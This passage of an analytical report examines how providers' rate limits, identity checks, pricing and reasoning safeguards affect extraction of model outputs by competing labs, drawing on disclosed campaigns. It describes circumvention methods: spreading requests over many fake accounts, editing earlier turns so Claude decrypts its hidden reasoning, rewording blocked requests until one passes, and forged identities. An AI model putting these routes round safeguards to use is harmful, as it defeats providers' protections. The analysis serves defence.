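Caching also weakens Anthropic's caps against the extraction of agent runs. When an agent resends its history at every step, Anthropic can cache the repeated text, storing it in processed form for reuse, and cached text doesn't count towards the input limit. In the earlier example of a 40-step run, only 40,000 of the 820,000 tokens in the requests were new. For the 5,016 runs behind *SWE-smith*, the counted input would fall from 4.1 billion tokens to about 200 million, which the Start tier's speed cap would allow in less than seven hours. The exemption is meant for honest programmers, whose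 agents also resend their history.

### What the tiers were built for

Any protection that rate and spending limits give against bulk extraction is mostly a side effect. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the API to overload it. Anthropic says its limits mitigate misuse, manage capacity and reduce accidental overspending, and that its low starting limits are meant to prevent fraud and abuse. Google introduced its ten-minute spending limits to protect customers from unexpected charges. Limits tied to payment history also reduce what a provider can lose to a customer who never pays, though none of the three gives that reason.

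Changes to OpenAI's limits are also consistent with this explanation. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that OpenAI raised the lowest paid tier's limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute in September 2025. That tier now gets a million tokens a minute on OpenAI's strongest models. Accounts can also qualify for higher spending limits more easily. According to the website ScriptByAI, OpenAI used to require 1,000 dollars in payments and a thirty-day wait before an account could spend 200,000 dollars a month. OpenAI's current table lists a requirement of 500 dollars and no wait.

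OpenAI has nearly abolished the period of worse treatment for newcomers that Friedman and Resnick's model describes. That makes sense for a company with more capacity to sell, and it helps customers that launch a product in their first week, but it also lets an extractor bring each replacement account up to full speed at once. Anthropic moved the other way when it replaced deposits with account history, because an extractor can pay a deposit on the first day but has to wait for a history.

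### Identity checks

OpenAI handles access to models separately from rate limits, so a high tier doesn't give a customer access to every model. For some models and features, the company asks customers to identify themselves.

OpenAI introduced an identity check for API customers in April 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that an organisation originally needed a government identity document from a supported country, and that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies and that the check would reduce unsafe use. Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025) suggested that OpenAI might also want to prevent theft of its intellectual property, since the company had investigated whether a group linked to the Chinese lab DeepSeek had taken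 data. That was the outlet's interpretation, and the reason it quoted from OpenAI does not mention copying.

OpenAI originally let one person verify about four organisations a year. By November 2026, its *API Organization Verification* limited each individual to one account or organisation and warned that further attempts might lead to blocked access. The applicant needs the physical document and may have to take a selfie. Some uses require a business check, either instead of the individual check or in addition to it. For the business check, OpenAI can ask for a registration number, a tax number and company documents and compare them with official records. An applicant who fails keeps the access they already had.

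OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of what the check unlocks, but developers have found that it includes at least one feature that matters for extraction, reasoning summaries. In *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?*, a developer posted an error message requiring an organisation to be verified before it can generate them. A reply in another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, gives the same requirement for GPT-5 models. Anthropic's test with student models showed that summaries are useful training data, so the identity check makes an extractor find a new person for each account that collects them.

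OpenAI requires more for its cybersecurity programme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. An individual must have a paid plan and a hardware security key (a small device that proves the owner is present at login) before starting the identity check. A key makes an account harder to steal or share among a team, but it does little against account splitting because one key can usually protect several accounts.

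Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a narrower use of similar checks. As of August 2026, the company was introducing them for "a few use cases", and customers could be asked to verify their identity when they tried to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Individuals show a physical document and may also have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. It does not say which capabilities or behaviour prompt a check, which makes the check harder to plan around but also leaves honest customers unsure whether they will face one. Google's tiers require a billing account and a payment record but no identity document.

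Published rules don't show how well a check works. OpenAI can forbid a second verification and still miss a person who uses a relative's passport, or an extractor who pays strangers to pass the check. In the cost model, the account cost $a$ depends on how often such attempts succeed, and no provider publishes their success rate.

Verifying a reseller's account doesn't identify the people who use it. Since October 2026, however, resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

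### Regional bans

Some extractors can't pass these checks honestly because of where they are. OpenAI blocked access from China in the summer of 2024, according to Dataconomy. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China, on national security grounds, and extends the ban to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

A provider can fairly easily ban a country by blocking its internet addresses and payment cards, but users there can fairly easily get round the ban with foreign ones. To ban a company's subsidiaries, the provider has to know who owns each customer. A registration number helps only if the provider traces ownership to the parent company, which costs far more than checking a passport. A ban in effect raises the price of an account for extractors, who have to pay somebody abroad for an account or for access, but it completely excludes an ordinary developer in China who wants to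 build a small application.

### Prices that fall with volume

The theory of volume pricing suggested that steep charges on heavy accounts would mostly hurt honest customers. Providers' standard prices include no such charges, and most of their price differences favour bulk use.

Anthropic discounts cached input to a fraction of the normal input price, so a customer who sends the same long instructions with every request pays much less per token than one who sends something new each time. An extractor using a prompt like the data-analyst one that Anthropic published could get this discount by keeping the role description the same and changing only the question at the end.

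Providers also offer batch processing, in which the customer submits a large file of requests and accepts a delay, and the provider works through them when it has spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged half the ordinary rate when they introduced their batch services in 2024. This suits an extractor who can wait. At half price, the lab's 10 billion tokens would cost 75,000 dollars instead of 150,000. That saving is almost four times the 20,000 dollars that accounts lasting ten days, at 20 dollars each, would add to the lab's costs.

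Batch limits are generous as well. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch even in the Start tier, so all 59,000 questions behind *s1* would fit into a single file. But with solutions of 5,000 tokens at half price, the answers would cost about 2,200 dollars, more than four times the Start tier's monthly spending cap. Google instead limits the number of queued tokens. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the limit rises from 5 million in Tier 1 to a billion in Tier 3.

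The largest customers negotiate their terms with providers. Anthropic sets limits individually for customers on its Custom tier, and OpenAI offers enterprises reserved capacity to make service more predictable. The contracts are private, but large buyers of computing normally get a discount for committing to a volume. An extractor posing as an ordinary enterprise could ask for the same terms, though it would have to deal with sales staff, who might ask what its product is.

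Providers discount cached text because it costs less to process, and batch work because it fills servers that would otherwise stand idle. If a provider withdrew these discounts to deter extraction, companies that summarise documents overnight or run coding agents would pay most of the cost.

### Flat-rate subscriptions and automated use

Tokens on a flat-rate subscription carry no extra charge up to the cap, so the average price per token falls with use. If a plan costs $F$ a month and a subscriber uses $u$ million tokens, the average price is $F/u$ per million. For example, on a 20-dollar plan that allows 10 million tokens a month, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays 2 dollars per million, while one who uses a tenth of it pays 20. Light users in effect subsidise heavy ones, and extractors have as much reason as anyone to use their whole allowance.

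Most subscribers stay well below their caps because they type slowly and sleep at night, but software can send requests quickly and at all hours. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, recounts a dispute this caused in 2026 between Anthropic and some of its honest customers. The article appeared on a platform for user-submitted content, so its details deserve some caution.

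Early in the year the agent program OpenClaw became popular, and many people connected it to their Claude subscriptions and left it running around the clock. Anthropic changed its servers to stop OpenClaw and several similar tools from working with subscriptions. In mid-February it revised its terms to allow subscription logins only in its own products, and on 4 April it banned third-party agents from subscriptions. It said these workloads put an "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. By one estimate, more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.

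In mid-June Anthropic announced a compromise. Automated use, including use through third-party programs, would draw on a separate monthly credit instead of the subscription's ordinary allowance. The credit would start at 20 dollars on the Pro plan, which 字母榜 estimated would pay for 10 to 30 medium-sized coding tasks. The change would have put a price on every automated token. About two hours after the announcement, Anthropic paused the change, withdrew the credits and said it would rethink how subscribers could use agents.

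Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* describes a different arrangement, in place by October. Subscribers to the two larger individual plans get 100 or 200 dollars a month to spend on the API, and Team plans get up to 500 dollars shared among their members. Pro subscribers get no credits. The credits come on top of the normal allowance, and new subscribers have to wait seven days before claiming them. Each plan can fund only one API account, and each API account can receive credits from only one plan.

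Anthropic's stated motive for these changes was capacity, and nothing in 字母榜's account suggests that it was trying to stop extraction. The two problems overlap, since extractors also run programs that query Claude around the clock. Charging for automated tokens would have removed the cheapest source of answers for an extractor with many subscriptions, but tens of thousands of hobbyists would have paid the charge too. The October credits slightly help extractors, because a hundred of the largest individual subscriptions now include up to 20,000 dollars of API use a month between them.

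### Anthropic's restriction on newer accounts

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic introduced several measures openly intended to counter extraction. They protect Claude's reasoning, which is more useful to an extractor than the final answer.

Claude's reasoning reaches API customers as encrypted "thinking blocks". In a multi-turn conversation, the customer's software sends the blocks back with each new message, and Claude can read them although the customer can't. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by editing the part of the conversation before a block. Anthropic calls such editing a common technique in extraction campaigns.

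The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the customer gets an error or can choose to have the block removed. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it saw the most concentrated extraction there.

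This differs from the slow start in Friedman and Resnick's model, because a new account never outgrows the restriction. For the four models with the cut-off date, an older account is worth more to an extractor than any account it can now open. Nobody can create more of these older accounts, so each one that Anthropic closes permanently reduces the supply. Extractors therefore have a reason to buy or steal them and to use them sparingly. On the two newest models, older accounts have no advantage, so this incentive should fade as extractors move on to better models.

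The rule is useful because Anthropic can apply it without having to recognise an extractor. The check is mechanical and works the same way for everyone it covers, including customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where Anthropic may see little of the traffic. However, honest developers who rewrite earlier turns, for instance to shorten a long conversation, have to change their software.

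Under a second restriction, on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can have Claude read the block. Previously an extractor could collect encrypted blocks, lose the account and decode the blocks through another one. Now it loses any blocks it hasn't decoded when Anthropic closes the account, which makes fast detection more valuable and storing blocks to decode later riskier. The cost model doesn't include this loss, because in it an extractor whose account is closed after half a day loses only future tokens.

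### Tighter limits and charges for blocked requests

Extractors can also ask the model for its reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, a model that sorts requests, to block these requests. According to 许, the classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. No classifier catches everything, so an extractor has reason to keep rewording a blocked request until one version gets through. Anthropic responded with two measures against repeated attempts.

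Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. In the cost model, this lowers the daily limit $q$, but only for accounts already detected by their behaviour. An extractor can avoid the tighter limits by making a few attempts on each account before switching to another, which costs little if accounts are cheap. The measure therefore works best where opening an account requires an identity document or a long history.

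Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged again for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and a share $s$ of an extractor's attempts succeed. It needs $1/s$ attempts on average for each success. If blocked attempts are free, each success costs $c$, and if they cost the same as successful ones, it costs

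$$\frac{c}{s}.$$

If one attempt in twenty gets through, charging for blocked requests makes each success twenty times as expensive. If the safeguard blocks 0.1 percent of an honest customer's requests, that customer pays about 0.1 percent more per answer, or 20 dollars on a bill of 20,000 dollars.

This is the clearest case of cost friction at a large provider. It avoids the main weakness of volume pricing, because a blocked request costs the same however many accounts an extractor splits its requests across. The total charge also rises as the classifier improves, since a lower $s$ means the extractor pays for more failed requests. The charge has no effect on an extractor who uses a stolen account, and it adds nothing to the cost of collecting final answers or summaries, which the classifier lets through.

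Even if the false positive rate averages 0.1 percent, it can be higher for some customers. A researcher who studies how models reason, or a company whose software often asks Claude to explain its earlier steps, will trigger the classifier more often than most. Honest requests may also make up a large share of those blocked. Suppose one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90 percent of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 extraction attempts and, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, 999 honest requests. Honest customers would bear more than half of the charges, though each charge would be small.

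The condition on false positives also restrains Anthropic. A company that charges for blocked requests earns money when it blocks legitimate ones by mistake, so without a limit on the false-positive rate it would have less reason to fix a safeguard that blocks too much. However, Anthropic measures the rate itself, and a customer who disputes a charge can't check it.

A provider's larger financial incentive is to let extraction continue. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing extractors' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. At 15 dollars per million tokens, each trillion would bring in 15 million dollars, although cached and batched tokens would bring in much less. Anthropic acknowledged that doing nothing is easier for a provider, because defences are expensive and extractors are paying customers.

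## What recorded extraction campaigns show

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the US government have all described extraction campaigns against American models. Their reports are observational evidence, since nobody ran an experiment comparing extractors under tight and loose limits. But they include enough numbers to check whether a limit on each account would have hindered an extractor.

### The disclosed campaigns

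In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. It said the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. An exchange is one request and its answer, and in some of DeepSeek's exchanges the answer was only a grade against a rubric.

Google's published case is smaller. According to CNAS, Google's threat intelligence team documented a single campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to collect a model's reasoning, equivalent to 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. At the $15 per million tokens assumed in the earlier cost model, those tokens would cost $15,000 to $37,500. One Google account in Tier 3 could spend that within two months, while an extractor confined to Tier 1 would need 60 to 150 accounts to spend it in one month.

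OpenAI mostly describes how extractors adapt. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection and third-party services to hide where accounts came from, according to the news site TechInformed. CNAS adds that OpenAI saw these methods change in response to its new protections.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes far larger campaigns. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. It also attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total.

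In a joint advisory released on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also describe extractors that switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and that test the quality of answers to detect tampering. The agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspect accounts, but this testing makes that less effective, because an extractor that notices the change can discard the bad answers and move to a new account.

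Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's disclosures, which gives the accusations some support, but the two lists are not independent because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. To identify who was behind the February campaigns, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and sometimes reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It matched some of the request metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign to that company's product roadmap. This is fairly specific evidence of who was responsible, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the counts it reported.

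The counts also include requests that were not written for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model and kept at least some of them for training. Part of the 190 million was therefore ordinary customer use. Such traffic is very hard to recognise because the questions come from real users. A price based on how unusual a query is, like the one Dziedzic and colleagues tested on photographs, would barely affect it.

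### Who is missing from the record

A twelvefold rise after February looks bad for access controls, since Anthropic had by then tightened verification for the most commonly abused types of account, but the rise may partly reflect better detection. Counts for a single company can also change a lot in a short time. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered an accusation from June, and by September the figure for Alibaba was more than five times as high. Some of that increase must be later traffic, and some may be older traffic that Anthropic had only just traced.

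We also cannot tell how much extraction would have taken place without the controls. The 190 million exchanges might have been 200 million, or a billion. Providers' logs don't include would-be extractors who were deterred by the price or the identity check, and published reports omit those who were never caught.

This matters most for small extractors, because every extractor named in these disclosures is a substantial company. The record is consistent with three explanations for their absence. Limits and checks may deter hobbyists and start-ups, as the cost model suggests they might. Small extractors could equally be going undetected, because a few thousand requests give a detector little evidence, or providers may catch them and not think them worth a public announcement.

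### How much each account collected

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 per account. To turn that into money, one needs the length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not publish. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which made nearly all the exchanges. Divided among the 24,000 accounts, that is

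$$\frac{150\text{ to }400\text{ billion}}{24{,}000}\approx 6\text{ to }17\text{ million tokens per account},$$

or roughly 95 to 250 dollars of use at 15 dollars per million.

Lambert's total is 15 to 40 times the 10 billion tokens used by the well-funded lab in the cost model, which was based on 600 tokens per exchange. The longer exchanges implied by Lambert's total are more plausible for coding agents, because they resend their history at every step. At 600 tokens per exchange, the average account would have used only about 6 dollars' worth of tokens.

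As of late 2026, an account in Anthropic's Start tier or OpenAI's lowest paid tier can spend up to 500 dollars a month, and one in Google's lowest paid tier can spend up to 250. The caps may have been different during the campaigns, but the average account used no more in its lifetime than Google's cap now allows in a month. The speed caps would not have helped either. At the Start tier's limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute, an account can generate 6 million tokens in an hour and 17 million in less than three.

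A cap on total use would have constrained the average account only if it was set below that account's use, and even then the extractor could have opened more accounts. Suppose the true average was 250 dollars per account and the provider had capped each account at 125. The campaigns would have needed 48,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At 20 dollars each, the extra accounts would have added 480,000 dollars to the 6 million spent on tokens. An honest customer with one account would also have been limited to 125 dollars, less than a tenth of what the start-up in the cost model needs.

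The extractors may have paid much less than these dollar amounts, which measure usage. Anthropic says such campaigns typically depend on fake accounts set up with stolen cards, logins and API keys, so some of the bills went to other people.

### The spread behind the average

The 24,000 accounts averaged 670 exchanges each, but they may have been similarly active, or a few may have been busy while thousands did hardly anything. The February figures suggest that activity varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, each made more than 3,400 on average, at least five times the overall figure.

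The September disclosures allow a better comparison, because several of them give exchanges and accounts for the same activity.

| Activity | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |
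| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |

At their peak, Alibaba's accounts were about 150 times as busy as the accounts Moonshot used to forward requests. Each Alibaba account made more exchanges in a day than the average account in the February campaigns made in total.

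Some of these accounts would have reached a low spending cap. If Lambert's range holds for Alibaba, each account used 9 to 21 million tokens on the peak day, worth about $130 to $320, and at that rate would have exhausted a $500 monthly cap in two to four days. Either the accounts had higher limits, they used routes that the cap does not cover, or their exchanges were shorter than Lambert assumed, but the published figures don't show which.

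On the same assumption, Zhipu's accounts each used $420 to $1,060 worth in ten days. With a cap of $250 per account, the company would have needed between 460 and 1,160 accounts instead of 273. That would have been a real nuisance, but other companies in the table had thousands of accounts, so the cap would probably not have stopped the campaign.

Spreading requests across many accounts also makes extraction harder to detect. Alibaba's accounts might have triggered the US agencies' warning signs for heavy use. But an account that sends six requests a day looks like it belongs to someone who uses a chatbot at work, and only its connection to the other 5,379 reveals the extraction. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of proxy accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

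### What happened when a control got in the way

A few times in the recorded campaigns, a provider blocked something and could see what the extractor did next. We can learn more about the controls from these cases than from the totals.

Alibaba worked mainly through two pools of accounts. The first held nearly 5,000, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who ran them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which were also extracting outputs, sent requests through some of the same accounts.

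Losing 5,000 accounts at 20 dollars each costs 100,000 dollars. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost between 23 and 57 million dollars at ordinary prices, so the ban added less than half a percent to the cost. If each account had cost 2,000 dollars, replacing them all would have cost 10 million dollars, which even a large company would notice. The episode shows that bans do little when a new account requires only an email address and a virtual card, which is about the weakest identity check there is. It doesn't show how Alibaba would have coped with a check of passports or company records. Anthropic now requires some suspect accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail, but it has not published how many extractors fail and how many pass.

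Another episode is relevant to charging for blocked requests. Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards blocked the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the few that had worked.

If each test had used 5,000 tokens and Anthropic had charged for all of them, the whole search would have cost about 900 dollars. The formula in the previous section, in which a success costs $c/s$ when a share $s$ of attempts gets through, assumes that $s$ stays low. Here $s$ was low only while the lab was searching for a method that worked. Once it had found one, nearly every later request could succeed, leaving few blocked requests to charge for. A fee on blocked requests therefore needs a classifier that is updated quickly to catch new methods, so that the extractor has to search again.

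In the clearest case of an extractor giving up, Zhipu tried to collect answers on cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and stopped after the model's safeguards on that subject degraded the results. Neither a limit nor a price was involved. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

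A company can train on a model's outputs without having an account itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. In that case, a rate limit or an identity check affects the intermediary but not the company that trains the model.

### The fall reported in October 2026

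On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that its new measures had cut the number of Claude's reasoning tokens that extractors collect by around 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure does not cover final answers or summaries.

许 reports that Anthropic had also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It had turned away trillions of tokens, giving up meaningful revenue. That total is consistent with the campaign figures, since Alibaba's exchanges alone would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens if they were of the lengths Lambert gives.

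Two hours is fast, but may not be fast enough if the limits are generous. A Start account running at its full output speed could collect 12 million tokens in that time, about as much as the average account in the February campaigns collected in total. Lower limits for new accounts and fast closure therefore work much better together than either does alone. The two-hour figure also applies only to "some" accounts, so it can't be used to estimate how long a typical account stayed open.

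It is tempting to read the fall as a success for the price and the limits, since Anthropic introduced both in the same period. The harvest of reasoning can be written as

$$R=N\,s\,t,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed and $t$ the number of reasoning tokens that each success yields. Tighter limits, closed accounts and charges for blocked requests mostly reduce $N$. Classifiers reduce $s$, and so do the restrictions on which accounts can have Claude read its earlier reasoning. A tenfold fall in $R$ could come from a classifier that cuts $s$ from 50 to 5 percent while extractors try as often as ever. It could also come from a tenfold drop in attempts because extractors balked at the cost. Anthropic's published result gives $R$ and not the three factors.

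The timing makes the effects even harder to separate, as do changes to the classifiers. The charge for blocked requests resumed less than a month after the restriction on new accounts began and 18 days before the announcement.

The restriction allows a natural comparison, because older accounts are exempt from it on four of the models. If extraction fell much further among new accounts than among old ones, the restriction probably caused much of the drop. The comparison would still be imperfect, because extractors have a strong incentive to move their work to older accounts. The charge is harder to evaluate, since it started for everyone on the same day. Anthropic could learn more by introducing the next such charge for a random half of accounts first.

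It is also unclear how long the result will last. Anthropic says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt against the full set of defences. The lab's 12,000 tests suggest that such an attempt will come, and a figure measured within weeks of a change mostly reflects extractors who have not yet adapted.

The remaining few percent may also be enough for some purposes. If the reasoning from a campaign as large as Alibaba's fell by 99 percent, the remainder would still match about 1.5 million exchanges, almost twice the 800,000 worked solutions DeepSeek used to train its smaller models in 2025. If it fell by 90 percent, the remainder would match 15 million. An extractor on that scale had far more than it needed, so most of what it lost may be surplus. Anthropic itself says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A hundredfold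 reduction would be much more serious for a smaller extractor.

### How much distillation matters to Chinese models

How much a provider should spend on these controls, and how much it should burden honest customers, depends on how much harm extraction does. The US agencies take the strongest position on that harm. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

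CNAS also thinks the effect is large, and its first reason is volume. It says that even a third of the tokens in the February campaigns would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the supervised fine-tuning of R1. This is overstated, because a third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. Anthropic also found that the split was far from even. DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges, which would come to at most 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 data. The comparison holds up much better for MiniMax.

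Its second reason is that these are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, and spending so much effort on something useless would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a good argument that distillation is worth its cost to them, but a weaker one that the benefit is large, because the cost is so low. A company that gets its tokens cheaply, or charges them to somebody else's card, will collect them even if they help only a little.

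CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. China's market for expert-written training data is underdeveloped, which suggests that companies may be getting such data elsewhere. This evidence is suggestive, but an industry can use a method widely without depending on it.

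Lambert is more cautious, though he thinks the volume could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He compares it with the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. That data contains 20 billion tokens and could reasonably grow tenfold. But he calls quantity a crude measure of impact. Researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher model make the student model worse, and working out how to fit such answers into an existing training process takes skill.

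Some of the experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that extraction matters much. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, later reinforcement learning erased differences between distilled students, and a model at CTGT learned as much about financial reasoning from its own outputs as from a stronger teacher's. Both tests were fairly narrow, so they show only that the effect could be small. If it is small, it is harder to explain why Alibaba would make nearly 3 million exchanges in a day.

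The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argues that rapid Chinese progress does not show that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on extraction. That argument would be weaker if distillation turned out to matter little.

Better data could narrow the disagreement, but a direct test is not feasible. CNAS acknowledges that it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the extracted data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on more abstract tests. This pattern would be expected if they had learned from American answers, but CNAS points out that it would also be expected if companies with limited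 resources had focused on commercially valuable skills.

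## Prices in the resale market and movement between providers

An identity check deters extraction only if it makes accounts more expensive for extractors. Sellers openly advertise fake and verified accounts, so researchers can compare prices before and after a provider tightens its checks.

### What a verified account costs

The clearest comparison is an older market in phone-verified Google accounts. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) tracked it for ten months and bought 4,695 accounts for *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, from the same project, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues put the price at 8.5 to 50 cents per account, compared with less than a cent for Yahoo and Mail.ru email accounts. Google disabled 68 percent of the first batch within a month, so a buyer who needed one lasting account had to buy about three.

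During the study, sellers found a supply of free internet phone numbers, and prices fell by 30 to 40 percent. In January Google blocked the worst source and limited numbers from other internet phone services, and from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each. It probably didn't block those carriers because more than 90 percent of the people who registered through them were legitimate users. After these changes, prices returned to their earlier level. By April the sellers had largely dropped the blocked source, and some had switched to internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before.

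Prices therefore followed the strength of the check, but the amounts were small. On a 14-cent account, a 40 percent change is less than 6 cents, which may matter to a spammer with millions of accounts but not to an extractor who puts 100 dollars of use through each one. Repeating the check might have cost sellers more. Sellers typically controlled a phone number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for about a month, so many of the sellers' accounts would have failed a second phone check a week later.

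Phone verification is still cheap to get past in most countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to pass a text-message check. The underlying paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy them.

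A provider benefits from those rules only if it requires a number from such a country. Prices were much higher for WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89) than for Facebook's owner Meta ($0.08). The researchers note that WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number that reveals its country, so someone who wants an account to look Japanese has to buy a Japanese number. An extractor usually doesn't care which supported country its account appears to come from, so it can buy the cheapest number.

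Prices also respond to demand. In the month before national elections, account prices rose by 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, presumably because political campaigns were buying accounts. If prices rise after an AI provider tightens its checks, the cause could similarly be demand for a popular new model rather than the checks.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that suppliers use forged documents and deepfakes to pass checks that require a government document and a live selfie, or recruit people in poorer countries to pass them in person. These credentials should be much harder to fake than a phone number, but Qian gives no price for a verified Claude account. The nearest precedent is Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give each person one digital identity. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under 30 dollars. Worldcoin's credential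 resembles the once-per-person certificate that Friedman and Resnick proposed, and the trade in it shows a weakness in their proposal, since people limited to one certificate can still sell it.

The table converts these prices into a surcharge per million tokens, using the earlier cost model's limit of one million tokens a day per account.

| What the buyer gets | Price (dollars) | Surcharge if the account lasts ten days | Surcharge if it lasts half a day |
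|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone-verified Google account, 2014 | 0.09–0.50 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.17–1.00 |
| Text-message check, Britain | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Text-message check, United States | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Text-message check, Japan | 4.93 | 0.49 | 9.86 |
| Another person's identity, at the Worldcoin price | 30 | 3.00 | 60.00 |

With tokens at 15 dollars per million, a phone check adds almost nothing to the cost of extraction. Passing a check costs more than the tokens only when it requires a bought identity and the provider closes the account quickly. A working account also needs a payment method and an internet address, so these prices understate the account's full cost.

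### Resold access to American models in China

A large resale market has developed in China despite much stricter checks. According to Qian, Anthropic required a phone number, a foreign card and a matching billing address, and in September 2025 it extended its regional ban to companies majority-owned by firms in unsupported countries. It began checking selected users' documents in April 2026.

Resellers get round these checks by forwarding customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2026) describes resellers who advertise on public websites and take yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* found six resellers among the roughly 30 tenants of one Beijing office building.

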